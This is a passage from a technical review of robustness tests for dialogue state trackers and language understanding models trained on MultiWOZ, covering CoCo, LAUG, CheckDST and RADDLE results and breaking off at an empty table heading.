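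Value substitution lowered JGA more. With a list drawn mainly from values that occur in MultiWOZ's test set but not in its training set, JGA fell by up to 11.8 points. Some of those values are odd. The only replacement cuisines are "europeon", "brazliian" and "weish", and hotel parties range from 11 to 88 people. The reference state contains the misspelling too, so a tracker that corrected it to "european" would normally be marked wrong for that turn. A second list, with values from outside MultiWOZ, lowered JGA by about 10 points more than the first for all three trackers.

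The full method used the outside values and also varied which slots appeared together. In the "frequent" condition, a party size could appear with a day or a time, as it often does in MultiWOZ. In the "rare" condition, it could appear with a cuisine, an area or a price range. A third condition allowed nearly any combination within a domain. Scores fell as the combinations became rarer. On the hardest set, CoCo+ with rare combinations, TRADE's score fell from 49.4% to 18.6% and TripPy's from 61.3% to 35.5%.

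Lai and colleagues later trained the same three trackers themselves and got similar results, so the drop is not an accident of one training run. TRADE fell from 44.1% to 16.7%, SimpleTOD from 49.2% to 19.2% and TripPy from 57.7% to 28.4%.

TRADE's score of 18.6% overstates how well it handled the new requests. CoCo alters only turns in which the user states a requirement, so a turn in which the user just says thank you or asks for a phone number stays the same. TRADE's correct answers on these unchanged turns make up 13.8% of the whole test set, and its score could not fall below that figure however badly it handled the new requests. Excluding those 13.8 points, TRADE fell from 35.6 points to 4.8, a loss of 87%.

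Calculating TRADE's accuracy on the altered turns requires the number of unaltered turns, but the floor counts only those TRADE answered correctly. If TRADE answered between half and all of the unaltered turns correctly, its accuracy on the altered turns fell from between 41% and 49% to about 6%.

### Did the new requests make sense?

Such a large drop would mean little if the generated messages were nonsense or had the wrong labels, so Li and colleagues sampled 100 turns from the original test set along with their generated counterparts. Three people with a background in language technology judged, by majority vote, whether each message was fluent and fitted the conversation, and whether it expressed exactly the turn's goal.

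| Messages | Human-like | Goal correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written by people | 87% | 85% |
| Generated for the original goal | 90% | 91% |
| Generated, frequent combinations | 90% | 99% |
| Generated, any combination | 79% | 98% |
| Generated, rare combinations | 82% | 96% |

The generated messages matched their goals more often than the originals did, which is plausible given how many errors MultiWOZ 2.1 contains. Messages with rare combinations seemed slightly less human-like than the originals, but a five-point gap between samples of 100 could easily be due to chance. Label errors in 4% of the generated messages can't explain a 30-point drop.

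A second result supports this. When Li and colleagues removed the classifier, more messages with unwanted extra details got through, but the trackers' scores fell by only about one point. The few faulty messages that the classifier misses should lower scores even less.

The check has gaps. The judges looked at the goal of a single turn, while JGA depends on the whole accumulated state, including any wrong labels from earlier turns. The table also covers only messages that CoCo generated, not the value substitutions that CoCo+ adds. Finally, a message can be fluent and correctly labelled but still be one that no customer would send.

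### New values or new combinations?

Would users encounter the failures on rare combinations, or did performance collapse only because the researchers moved the test far from the training data?

Many of the combinations are ordinary. MultiWOZ's users seldom give a cuisine and a party size together, probably more because of their instructions than because of how people book tables. In the sample goal from Budzianowski and colleagues, the user first looks for a suitable restaurant and then, "once you find" it, books for a certain number of people. A customer without such instructions might well give both details at once. Real customers also seem to supply more details overall. *NatCS* (2023), a study of customer-support dialogues, counts about 7.3 acts of giving a slot value per real conversation, against an estimated 3.4 in MultiWOZ. These totals don't show how many details customers put into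 one message.

In the outside list of values, restaurant parties have 30 to 39 people, hotel stays last 30 to 39 nights, and the railway stations are in southern California. A generated message can therefore be a request for a train from Van Nuys to Oceanside for 37 people, in a conversation that began in Cambridge. This is a valid input because a person could easily write it, but a booking service in Cambridge would hardly ever receive it.

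Li and colleagues' figures suggest that new values caused most of the loss. Value substitution alone lowered scores by up to about 22 points, counting both lists, while TRADE lost 30.8 points in total on the hardest set. That leaves about nine points for the new combinations, or more if new values lowered TRADE's score by less than the maximum. The remainder also includes the effect of altering turns that value substitution couldn't change.

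They also ran CoCo, without the fallback, with one operation switched off at a time:

| Operations | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, change and add | 26.2% | 31.6% | 42.3% |
| No dropping | 25.7% | 31.1% | 42.1% |
| No adding | 30.4% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| No changing | 34.1% | 40.9% | 48.3% |

Changing values reduced the performance of TRADE and SimpleTOD the most, while adding slots had a larger effect on TripPy, which copies its values. But these results don't separate the effect of unfamiliar values from that of unfamiliar combinations, because an added slot also takes its value from the outside list. Separating the two would require a test with unfamiliar combinations of familiar values.

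Ray, Shen and Jin (2023), in *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding*, ran a test of that kind on single sentences. They used two collections of requests, one about flights and one about music, weather and restaurants. They removed from the training data every sentence with more than one slot whose combination of slots also occurred in the test set. They then replaced unfamiliar values in the test sentences with familiar ones. A model based on BERT, a pretrained language model, lost about 1 point of F1 on the flight requests and 3 on the others. These losses overstate the effect of new combinations, because the second training set had also shrunk from 13,784 sentences to 1,939.

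A 3-point loss in F1 matters more when every slot has to be right. If F1 is treated as the accuracy on each slot, the chance of getting all three slots in a message right falls from about 92% to 83%, which is still a much smaller drop than in CoCo. The number of slots had a bigger effect than their combination. When Ray and colleagues trained the model only on sentences with at most two slots and tested it on longer requests, it lost 5 to 7 points. CoCo also makes messages longer when it adds slots, so some of the damage attributed to rare combinations may come from the number of slots instead.

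Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Counterfactual Matters*, keeping the slot combinations the same and changing only the values. They tested TRADE and two related generative trackers, MERET and LCDSG. For each test dialogue, they replaced a chosen share of the values throughout the conversation with others from MultiWOZ's own list and updated the labels to match.

| Values replaced | TRADE | MERET | LCDSG |
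|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.13% | 50.91% | 51.03% |
| 20% | 38.26% | 39.77% | 40.84% |
| 50% | 25.95% | 26.86% | 28.19% |
| 100% | 15.53% | 16.27% | 17.59% |

MERET's score fell the most of the three, dropping 34.64 points from 50.91% to 16.27%. TRADE scored lower than it did on CoCo's hardest set, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Huang and colleagues altered whole dialogues, so an early mistake could spoil every later turn, and few turns were left to keep the score up as they do in CoCo.

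Huang and colleagues trace the failure partly to how often each value occurs. Cambridge is the departure station in 46.8% of cases in the unaltered test set, which closely matches the training data, but in only 3.7% after the researchers replaced all the values. The error rate for that slot rose from 2.55% to 20.69%, and the F1 score for Cambridge fell from 0.956 to 0.321. If the tracker still recognised nearly every mention of Cambridge, an F1 of 0.321 would mean that about four in five of its predictions of Cambridge were wrong. Qian and colleagues saw SimpleTOD make the same error when it added Cambridge to a request that never mentioned it.

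The way TRADE produces values also explains part of the drop. The accuracy of the component that decides whether a slot has a value barely changed, from 97.6% to 96.8%, but that of the component that writes the value fell from 89.5% to 56.8%. With less familiar values, TRADE would work best by copying more from the dialogue, which contains the answer. In the train domain, however, p_gen, the weight on its general vocabulary, rose, so it copied less.

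The results show fairly clearly that TRADE and related models usually detected that the user had named a station but often recorded the wrong one. The cause is a shift in distribution, so users would encounter this failure wherever their requests differ from the training data. It might be rare in a service whose customers mostly travel to and from Cambridge, but it would be common if the same model were used in another city.

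Some of CoCo's unusual values would also cause problems for the Cambridge service. MultiWOZ's users usually give a day of the week for hotel bookings, but the outside list uses dates, such as April 14th, as many real customers do. TripPy should be able to copy the date from the message, yet hotel day was among the slots where its accuracy fell most on the hardest set. CoCo therefore found failures that matter in practice, but it also included unlikely requests, such as those for 37 train tickets, so TRADE's score of 18.6% is not an estimate of how often it would satisfy real customers.

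### Training on generated requests

If the trackers failed because they had seen too few kinds of request, training on more kinds should help. Li and colleagues generated new messages for the training dialogues, again with rare combinations, and retrained all three trackers. TripPy's score rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on the hardest set and from 61.3% to 62.6% on the clean test set. Under TripPy's own scoring rules, adding eight times as much generated data as original data raised the clean score from 55.0% to 60.5%.

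The recovery on the hardest set is impressive, but the test was lenient because its outside names, dates and numbers had the same form as those used in training, although none were repeated. The training list has parties of 20 to 29 and dates in March, while the test has parties of 30 to 39, dates in April and a different set of Californian stations. After retraining, TripPy had learned that a party can be large and that a day can be given as a date. The experiment doesn't show how it would handle a kind of value missing from both lists.

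Lai and colleagues provide a more informative comparison. They trained the trackers with several kinds of extra data, including their own, called CUDA. A CUDA user may also accept a recommendation, switch to another domain or refer back to something said earlier. These are the scores on CoCo's hardest set:

| Extra training data | TripPy | TRADE | SimpleTOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
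| New values only | 39.4% | 16.4% | 26.3% |
| CUDA | 48.8% | 17.8% | 29.3% |
| CoCo | 56.5% | 18.0% | 30.6% |

Lai and colleagues call the last row an unfair comparison because CoCo generated both the training data and the test. Judging by the other rows, new values alone account for 11 points of TripPy's 28-point gain with CoCo data, and the more varied requests in CUDA add another 9. The remaining 8 may come largely from training on data from the same generator that produced the test. This breakdown is rough because Lai and colleagues took CUDA's values from CoCo's outside list, and some may also appear in the test.

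Generated data doesn't reliably make trackers more robust, since TRADE hardly benefits from any of the extra data. CoCo data lowered its score on the clean test set from 44.1% to 43.5%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported gains for all three trackers on both sets. TRADE is the only one of the three that isn't built on a large pretrained language model, which may limit what it can learn from more examples.

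These trackers are now outdated, and larger language models do better at a related task, though not reliably. Dokme and Heck built pairs of dialogues from MultiWOZ. Both dialogues in a pair contain the same two values, and only a final cue determines which one the user currently wants. In 2026, the share of pairs in which a model got both dialogues right ranged from 2.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

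## The LAUG experiment: paraphrase, noise, speech errors and 240 real utterances

CoCo changed what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues built a toolkit called LAUG, short for "language understanding augmentation", to imitate users who want the same things as MultiWOZ's tourists but phrase their requests differently, stumble over their words, or are misheard by the system. They then compared its results with recordings of people making requests in their own words.

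### Four ways to alter a message

The LAUG paper applies all four alterations to one message: "I'm leaving from Leicester and should arrive in Cambridge by 13:45."

| Alteration | Altered message | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes | "I'm leaving from Leicester and in arrive should Cambridge by 06:54" | the arrival time becomes 06:54 |
| Paraphrase | "Departing from Leicester and going to Cambridge. I need to arrive by 13:45." | unchanged |
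| Speech recognition | "I'm leaving from lester", with the time as "thirteen forty five" | follows the transcript |
| Disfluency | "King's College sorry, I mean Cambridge" as the destination | unchanged |

For the word changes, a program replaces some words with synonyms and inserts, deletes or swaps others. These edits leave the slot values alone, so the label stays correct. A separate operation replaces a slot value with an unfamiliar one and updates the label to match.

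For the paraphrases, a language model called SC-GPT writes a new message that expresses the same dialogue acts but changes about 74% of the words. People say less once the topic is clear, so the researchers mark a user's first mention of a domain to make the model write a fuller message there. A filter removes paraphrases that lose or add information.

LAUG simulates speech errors by reading the message aloud with a text-to-speech program and transcribing the audio with the recogniser DeepSpeech2. This changes about 41% of the slot values. LAUG then updates the label to match the transcript and drops any value too garbled to find there. The model is not penalised for missing the dropped values, which makes the test more lenient than a real call.

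Disfluency covers pauses ("um"), repeated words, false starts and self-corrections. A model trained on recorded telephone conversations predicts where the pauses and repeats go. To create a self-correction, LAUG puts a wrong value and a phrase like "sorry, I mean" before the right value.

### What each alteration cost

The measure is F1 on the dialogue acts of a single message, not the joint goal accuracy (JGA) used for CoCo.

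Liu and colleagues trained five models on MultiWOZ 2.3. Among them, BERT classifies the message and labels its words, while GPT-2, a small general language model, generates the dialogue acts as text. CopyNet also generates them as text, partly by copying from the message, but it has no pretraining.

| Test set | BERT | GPT-2 | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 91.53 | 90.97 |
| Word changes | 90.96 | 85.35 | 85.25 |
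| Paraphrase | 88.51 | 88.23 | 87.40 |
| Speech recognition | 82.35 | 80.74 | 71.06 |
| Disfluency | 85.98 | 84.33 | 77.66 |

BERT lost 6.45 points on average over the four altered sets. A version pretrained further on task-oriented dialogues lost 6.14, so the extra training hardly helped. CopyNet lost the most, nearly 20 points on the speech errors. In the Leicester example, it copied words from two different parts of the transcript and gave the destination as "cambridge forty".

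An 11-point loss of F1 compounds when a system has to understand a whole conversation. MultiWOZ dialogues contain about 11 user dialogue acts on average. If we treat F1 as the chance of getting each act right, BERT's chance of getting all of them right falls from about 46% to 11%. This is only a rough guide to the effect on a tracker, because some of the acts are requests for information, which don't affect the dialogue state. Later experiments tested trackers directly on some of LAUG's alterations.

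Self-corrections cause most of the loss from disfluency. When Liu and colleagues left out only these, BERT's score rose from 85.98 to 91.05, recovering 5.07 of the 7.42 points it had lost. Leaving out only the pauses recovered 2.08 points, and repeats and false starts made almost no difference. In the example message, BERT and GPT-2 both recorded King's College as the destination. A wrong value is often worse than a missing one, because a system will probably ask for a missing destination but may sell a ticket to the wrong one.

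These models date from 2020 or earlier, but current systems still have trouble with self-corrections. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on recorded requests. The best one completed 59% of the tasks with a self-correction and 60% of all tasks. A pipeline of separate speech recognition and language models completed only 18% of the tasks with a self-correction, compared with 45% of all tasks.

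### Typed noise in two other studies

Krone, Sengupta and Mansour studied typed messages at Amazon. In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (2021), they tested six phenomena common in a live dialogue service: misspellings, capital letters, abbreviations, synonyms, paraphrases and changed word forms. They added these to two older test sets, ATIS (flight enquiries) and Snips (commands to a voice assistant). Trained staff wrote the last four kinds by hand without changing the slot values, and a program produced the capitals and misspellings.

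The model was again based on BERT. On average, the noise lowered its accuracy on intents (the kind of request the user is making) by 13.5 points and its F1 on slots by 18.9 points. Three quarters of the slot loss comes from messages typed entirely in capitals, which cut slot F1 on Snips from 96.3 to 5.0. This version of BERT treats capitals as different letters and breaks a word like "WOULD" into fragments, most of them single letters. Converting text to lower case, in training and in use, should avoid the problem. Excluding the all-capitals messages, the average loss is 6.1 points for intents and 5.6 for slots.

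Some of the other figures differ between two versions of the same work. In the workshop paper, synonyms lowered intent accuracy on ATIS by 39 points and paraphrases by 6. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling in Goal-oriented Dialog* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021), a fuller version, reports drops of about 20 and 19 points respectively, with test sets of the same size. Both versions trace the synonym errors to the same shortcut. The model had learned that "flight" signals a flight enquiry and "plane" a question about aircraft, so swapping the two words changed its answer. A model's reliance on this shortcut may vary between training runs. After training with synonyms added, accuracy on the synonym test was about 90% in both versions.

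In their paper *NATURE*, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021) found a much larger loss. Their ten operators alter text to imitate speech. They add fillers, replace a word with a synonym, or substitute a similar-sounding word, such as "which" for "watch". Each test message gets one change. Ending messages with a phrase like "if you can" or "please and thank you" cut the better model's accuracy from 80.6% to 40.3% over three datasets.

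This accuracy counts a message as right only if the intent and every slot are right. On the same messages, intent accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.7% and slot F1 from 88.2 to 75.0, so the same weakness can appear as a loss of 3, 13 or 40 points depending on the measure. The likely cause is that commands in the training data often end with a slot value, so the model treats the polite ending as part of that value. Sengupta and colleagues found that BERT similarly included the full stop after "Pittsburgh" in the city name. The fault matters because customers do say "please", but it may be easy to fix. Training on punctuated messages raised slot F1 on Sengupta and colleagues' punctuated test from 87.8 to 93.5.

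The synonym operators in NATURE are a less convincing test. One replaces an adverb or, if there is none, a noun. It turned "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" into "add prior to sxsw fresh playlist", from which nobody could recover the original request. In a survey, 14 researchers judged the original intent label reasonable for 86% to 89% of the altered messages, compared with about 98% of the unaltered ones.

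The three studies agree more closely when compared on similar scores. A randomly chosen NATURE operator lowered slot F1 by 7.5 points on average. Amazon's noise, excluding capitalization, lowered it by 5.6, and LAUG's alterations lowered BERT's F1 on dialogue acts by 6.45. From these results alone, one might expect real users to lower a BERT-based model's F1 by five to ten points.

### The test with real speakers

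Liu and colleagues sampled 120 combinations of one to three dialogue acts from MultiWOZ's test set. For each combination, a speaker expressed the same meaning in two ways, in their own words. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever background noise there was. DeepSpeech2 transcribed the 240 utterances, and people checked the labels.

BERT's F1 was 93.40 on the clean test set, 86.95 on average over the synthetic ones, and 65.22 on the 240 real utterances. The drop from clean to real was 28.18 points, more than four times the average synthetic drop. MILU, an older model without pretraining, fell by almost as much, from 91.33 to 63.55. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is roughly five points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

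Liu and colleagues conclude that LAUG reflects real-world robustness problems well. That is reasonable for the kinds of problem, but LAUG understates how large they are. Even on the hardest synthetic set, with speech recognition errors, the score was 17 points higher than on real speech. Some later researchers are more cautious about synthetic audio. *From Text to Voice* (2026), for example, treats it as an optimistic proxy for real calls.

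### Why real speech was so much harder

Liu and colleagues explain the gap by the fact that a real utterance can combine several difficulties, while each synthetic set tests one kind. This is probably part of the answer, but it can't easily account for all of it. Suppose every utterance contained all four alterations, and each took away the same share of BERT's score as it did alone:

$$93.40 \times 0.974 \times 0.948 \times 0.882 \times 0.921 \approx 70$$

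BERT would still score about 70, five points more than it did on real speech. And few people correct themselves in every sentence, so the real mixture should have been milder than this. The difficulties could make one another worse, but when the researchers sorted BERT's errors by hand, only 12 of the 48 involved more than one kind. (Forty-eight is a surprisingly low count for an F1 of 65 on 240 utterances, so it may not cover every error.)

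The most common cause in that count was variety of wording, which contributed to 21 of the 48 errors. For example, BERT produced no output when one speaker asked an ordinary question, "How much should I pay for the train ticket?" LAUG's paraphrases are less likely to include such a question because SC-GPT was trained on MultiWOZ and tends to rephrase requests as MultiWOZ's users would.

Two later studies kept the wording fixed and found a smaller difference between synthetic and human voices. *VoxMind* (2026) compared 150 requests read by a speech synthesiser with recordings of people saying the same requests. The system chose the right tool for 93.3% of the synthetic requests and 86.0% of the recorded ones, a gap of about 7 points, even though 60 of the recordings had deliberate stutters, hesitations or background noise. *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural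 Language Understanding* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's output stayed the same when the transcript contained errors. The rates for synthetic and recorded speech differed by only 3 percentage points on average, although about 16% of words were transcribed wrongly in the recordings, compared with 11% to 12% in the synthetic speech.

If a human voice lowers the score by about 7 points when the wording is fixed, much of LAUG's 17-point gap between synthetic and real speech probably comes from the speakers' wording. The systems differ too much to divide the gap exactly. Testing BERT on hand-typed transcripts of the same 240 utterances would have separated the effect of wording from the effect of the recogniser, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

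The recogniser certainly caused some of the errors. DeepSpeech2 dates from 2015, when it had word error rates of 5.3% on clear audiobook recordings and 13.3% on harder ones. Spontaneous speech into a laptop is harder still to recognise. In one of the 240 utterances, DeepSpeech2 turned "please" into "police", and MILU recorded the police as a second destination. A newer recogniser would make fewer mistakes, but when Kubis and colleagues used Whisper, a much stronger recogniser from 2022, slot F1 still fell from 0.80 to 0.61 on synthetic speech. Part of that drop is probably due only to formatting, such as "10" for "ten".

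The test set may also have faults. One transcript reads "The train from Cambridge arrives at seventeen o'clock", but the reference label gives Cambridge as the destination. BERT made the same mistake, so it wasn't penalized. It did lose credit for recording the time as "seventeen" without "o'clock", though a booking system could easily have handled that. "Seventeen o'clock" also suggests that some of the speakers weren't native English speakers. That would make the recordings harder to transcribe, but plenty of real customers aren't native speakers either.

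Wording still matters for much newer models. In 2023, *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* reported that wordier requests lowered ChatGPT's score for extracting slots from 71.43 to 55.56, and typing errors lowered it to 40.65. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants and used automatic checks to confirm that the meaning stayed the same. When users hinted at what they wanted instead of asking directly, gpt-5.6-terra's success rate fell from 52.7% to about 30% on one set of tasks and from 90.7% to 80% on another. Casual wording had no statistically clear effect. The agents mostly failed by leaving out necessary actions, and they didn't take significantly more wrong ones.

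These results also help explain why experiments have found different effects from paraphrasing. Translating messages into German and back lowered the scores of the trackers in CoCo by at most 2 points, and SC-GPT's paraphrases lowered BERT's score by about 5. Both methods produce fairly direct requests. A test made only of such paraphrases would miss the kind of rewording that hurt gpt-5.6-terra most.

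### What training on altered data fixed

Liu and colleagues also trained the models on a mixture of original and altered messages, with equal amounts of each and all four alterations in equal shares. BERT's score on the clean test set hardly changed, but it recovered much of what it had lost on the synthetic sets:

| Test set | Points lost | Points regained | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | 2.44 | 1.27 | 52% |
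| Paraphrase | 4.89 | 0.94 | 19% |
| Speech recognition | 11.05 | 7.51 | 68% |
| Disfluency | 7.42 | 6.73 | 91% |
| Average of the four | 6.45 | 4.11 | 64% |
| Real speakers | 28.18 | 3.90 | 14% |

The gain on real speech, 3.90 points, is nearly as large as the average gain on the synthetic sets. It is within the margin of error for a single score but probably genuine, because both versions of BERT were tested on the same utterances and MILU also improved, by 3.22 points. The altered data is therefore worth using. But training solved almost two thirds of the problem on the synthetic sets and only about a seventh on real speech, so the synthetic results alone overstate how much of the problem it solves.

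The disfluency result shows how this can happen. LAUG builds its self-corrections by a simple recipe, so a model can learn to ignore the value before "sorry, I mean" and keep the one after it. That rule works on almost every synthetic self-correction, but people also correct themselves in other ways.

Training helped least with paraphrases, and varied wording was the most common source of error with real speakers. The number of hand-sorted errors that involved wording fell only from 21 to 20 after training. BERT still gave no answer to the question about the price of a train ticket.

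Training BERT on some of LAUG's alterations gave it little or no help with the others. When the researchers left disfluency out of the altered training data, BERT scored 85.22 on the disfluent test set, slightly below the 85.98 it had reached with no altered data. Leaving out any of the other three alterations likewise removed most or all of the gain on that alteration's test set. Training on LAUG's data would therefore probably do little for difficulties that LAUG doesn't imitate. Adding more of the same data doesn't help much either, since BERT's scores levelled off once the altered messages amounted to half the original training set.

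Sengupta and colleagues found more transfer between kinds of noise. Training on synonyms raised intent accuracy on ATIS paraphrases from 77.8% to 91.0%, perhaps because synonyms and paraphrases both break the link between "flight" and one particular intent. Transfer to messages in capitals was only partial. Training on misspellings raised slot F1 on ATIS messages in capitals from 22.7 to 50.1, while training on capitals raised it to 94.9.

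The benefit of training on synthetic noise also depends on how closely the noise matches what people write. Krone and colleagues trained models on rule-generated abbreviations and tested them on human-written ones. The generated abbreviations covered 74% of the human ones in Snips but only 40% in ATIS, where people shortened travel terms, such as "tix" for "tickets". On Snips, training recovered 9.6 of the 10.6 points of slot F1 lost to abbreviations and all of the lost intent accuracy. On ATIS, it recovered 13.2 of the 16 points lost in slot F1 but only 2.4 of the 9.5 lost in intent accuracy.

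## CheckDST and RADDLE: comparing answers to clean and altered inputs

The experiments with CoCo and LAUG compare a model's average score on the original messages with its average score on the altered ones. This comparison can hide failures. Suppose a tracker gets 60 of 100 turns right in their original wording and 60 right after paraphrasing, but only 40 turns are right both times. Paraphrasing made the tracker get 20 turns wrong that it had gotten right before, but the average didn't drop because it also got 20 others right that it had gotten wrong.

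To catch such failures, Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2022), in *Know Thy Strengths*, compare the answers turn by turn. Their toolkit, CheckDST, reports the consistent joint goal accuracy (cJGA), which is the share of turns that a tracker gets right in both forms:

$$\mathrm{cJGA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(z_i) = f(\tilde{z}_i) = 1\right]$$

Here f(z_i) is 1 if the tracker gets the whole state right on the original turn i, and f(z̃_i) is 1 if it does so on the altered turn. In the example, cJGA is 40%.

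### How much an average can hide

A turn that is right in both forms is also right in each form separately, so cJGA can't be higher than either average:

$$\mathrm{cJGA} \le \min\left(\mathrm{JGA},\ \widetilde{\mathrm{JGA}}\right)$$

The second term is the JGA on the altered turns. The paper's version of the bound has a third term, 1 − |JGA − J̃GA|, but this is never below the lower of the two scores, so it has no effect. The paper also gives the limit on cJGA as 75% for scores of 80% and 60%, but the correct limit is 60%. A workshop version of the study, *CheckDST* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2022), used a different definition that fits the 75% figure. It leaves out turns that are wrong in both forms, so the opening example would score 40 out of 80, or 50%. Figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

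cJGA also has a lower limit. If 40 of 100 turns are wrong in each form, at most 80 are wrong in at least one, so at least 20 must be right in both. In general, cJGA is at least JGA + J̃GA − 1. The gap between the two limits is 100% minus the higher score, so the averages leave cJGA uncertain when scores are middling, as they often are on MultiWOZ, and nearly determine it when scores are close to 100%. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), current tool-calling models succeed on 97.9% of clean inputs on average and on 77.3% when the user's request is altered. If both figures cover the same tasks, the models get between 75.2% and 77.3% right in both forms, so a joint score would add little to the averages.

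Current language models often choose their words partly at random. When they do, some of the disagreement between their answers to the original and altered inputs would have occurred without any alteration. Running the original input twice would show how much. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore separates an agent's robustness to rewording from its consistency over repeated runs on the same input. The generating trackers in CheckDST mostly avoid this randomness because they usually pick the most likely word at each step.

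### The ranking reverses

Cho and colleagues trained each tracker five times on MultiWOZ 2.3 and reported the median scores. They took paraphrases and disfluencies from LAUG, and made unseen names by scrambling the letters of existing ones, so that Cambridge became "mbadgceir". TripPy and its variant ConvBERT-DG, which had extra training on open-domain conversations, copy most values from the dialogue. The other three trackers, all based on BART, generate the state as text.

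| Tracker | Clean JGA | Paraphrase, cJGA | Disfluency, cJGA | Unseen names, cJGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 62.3% | 36.2% | 27.7% | 16.5% |
| ConvBERT-DG | 62.0% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 16.2% |
| BART-DST | 52.5% | 43.0% | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| SOLOIST | 54.8% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 10.7% |
| MUPPET-DST | 54.9% | 45.4% | 39.1% | 7.8% |

TripPy beats BART-DST by almost 10 points on the clean test set but trails it by 7 points on paraphrases and 9 on disfluencies. Dividing cJGA by clean JGA gives the share of a tracker's correct answers that stayed correct after the alteration. This share is 58% for TripPy and 82% for BART-DST on paraphrases, and 44% and 70% on disfluencies. With unseen names, TripPy is ahead again, at 26% against 19%. For a phone line, BART-DST would probably be the better choice despite its lower clean score.

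Copying easily explains TripPy's lead on names. It only has to mark where "mbadgceir" begins and ends, while a generator has to spell it out piece by piece. It is less clear why copying trackers cope worse with rewording, and Cho and colleagues call the result surprising. One likely reason is that TripPy carries its earlier state, mistakes included, from turn to turn, while BART-DST rereads the whole conversation. (The same design seems to help TripPy when the user refers back to something, as in "the same day as the restaurant booking". Its JGA on such turns is 37.0%, against 25.5% for BART-DST.)

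The labels may also have hurt TripPy's results a little. Liu and colleagues found that their paraphrases changed 13.3% of slot values. CheckDST scores answers against the official MultiWOZ labels, so it could mark a tracker wrong for copying a changed value exactly. But TripPy did even worse on the disfluencies, which changed only 0.4% of values.

Liu and colleagues had concluded that classification models such as BERT are more robust than generative ones such as GPT-2. Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when their results are split by type of alteration. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-2's F1 by 3.3 points and BERT's by 4.9, and disfluency lowered them by 7.2 and 7.4. BERT's average drop was smaller only because word changes, which included unfamiliar slot values, lowered its F1 by 2.4 points and GPT-2's by 6.2.

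TripPy's lead on the clean test set in CheckDST is less secure than it looks, because it depends on the scoring. Leaving out the "dontcare" slots raises the generative trackers' scores by more than five points. In the workshop version of the paper, BART-DST was only 1.3 points behind TripPy.

The second is TripPy's lead on unseen names. The workshop version has the opposite result, with 3.3% for TripPy and 19.8% for BART-DST. The change of definition can't explain this, because leaving out turns that are wrong in both forms can only raise the percentage, and TripPy's fell from 16.5%. Either TripPy's predictions or the test must have changed. BART-DST's lead on paraphrases and disfluencies appears in both versions.

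### Longer training and invented names

Researchers usually save copies of a model during training and keep the one with the highest JGA on the development set. Cho and colleagues tested copies saved from a quarter of the way through the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to the tenth epoch. After the second epoch, clean JGA kept rising, while most of the robustness scores stopped improving or fell. This makes sense because the development set contains largely the same names as the training set, so memorising them raises clean JGA.

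For each tracker, the researchers then examined 100 cases with scrambled names that an early copy had got right and the final copy got wrong. The final copies of TripPy and ConvBERT-DG left the slot empty in over 80% of these cases. The generators left about 60% empty and filled the rest incorrectly, for example by shortening "osdi jkal" to "osjkal". Choosing the copy that performs best on altered development dialogues would be an obvious fix, though it would probably lower clean accuracy slightly.

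CheckDST also measures how often a predicted name appears anywhere in the conversation. The figure is 100% for TripPy by design. For BART-DST it is 94.8% on the clean test set and 75.4% on the scrambled one, so about a quarter of the names it predicted on the scrambled set were not in the conversation. These include misspelled copies like "osjkal" and names memorized from the training data. The memorized names are probably worse for a customer because they can lead to a booking at the wrong hotel, whereas a database search for "osjkal" finds nothing and the system can ask again.

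As a remedy, Cho and colleagues built PrefineDST by training BART on eight other datasets before training it on MultiWOZ. These datasets were meant to teach it to copy text exactly, recognise paraphrases and work out what pronouns refer to. The paper describes them as non-dialogue data, but one of them, Schema-Guided Dialogue, consists of task-oriented conversations.

PrefineDST scored 55.7% on the clean test set, 46.1% on paraphrases, 41.8% on disfluencies and 11.0% on unseen names, beating BART-DST on all four. The share of correct answers that stayed correct after paraphrasing was 83%, against 82% for BART-DST, so most of the gain on paraphrases reflects better accuracy on clean inputs. For disfluencies the share rose modestly, from 70% to 75%. Unseen names remained a problem, and prior training on more tasks doesn't seem to solve it, since MUPPET-DST was trained on more than 40 and has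 the lowest score on names.

### RADDLE: little training data and a checklist

*RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests robustness in systems trained on very few examples. The benchmark provides 50 training dialogues for each of four MultiWOZ domains (attractions, trains, hotels and restaurants). It scores both the dialogue state and the replies, and repeats the tests on altered conversations.

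For language variation, crowd workers rewrote each user message in four ways: as a paraphrase, in more words, in fewer words and with typing errors. They had to keep the slot values unchanged. For speech errors, the researchers converted the messages to audio, added background noise and transcribed the result, with a word error rate of 30%. To test unseen entities, they put new values into dialogues from a separate domain, setting reminders. For out-of-domain requests, the system has to notice that a message is unrelated to its task, as when a user looking for a college to visit suggests going for a walk because the weather is nice.

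The best existing system was SOLOIST, here built on GPT-2 with extra training on dialogue data. Peng and colleagues also trained an adversarial version of it. Adversarial training adds a small disturbance δ to the numbers that represent the words of a training example x. It picks the disturbance that increases the model's error L the most, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

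$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_\delta L_\theta(x+\delta)\right]$$

The disturbed numbers may not correspond to any real sentence, so it was unclear whether this would help with real rewording. In the table, the combined score is BLEU, which measures how closely a reply matches the human one, plus the average of the inform and success rates.

| Test set | JGA, SOLOIST | JGA, adversarial | Combined, SOLOIST | Combined, adversarial |
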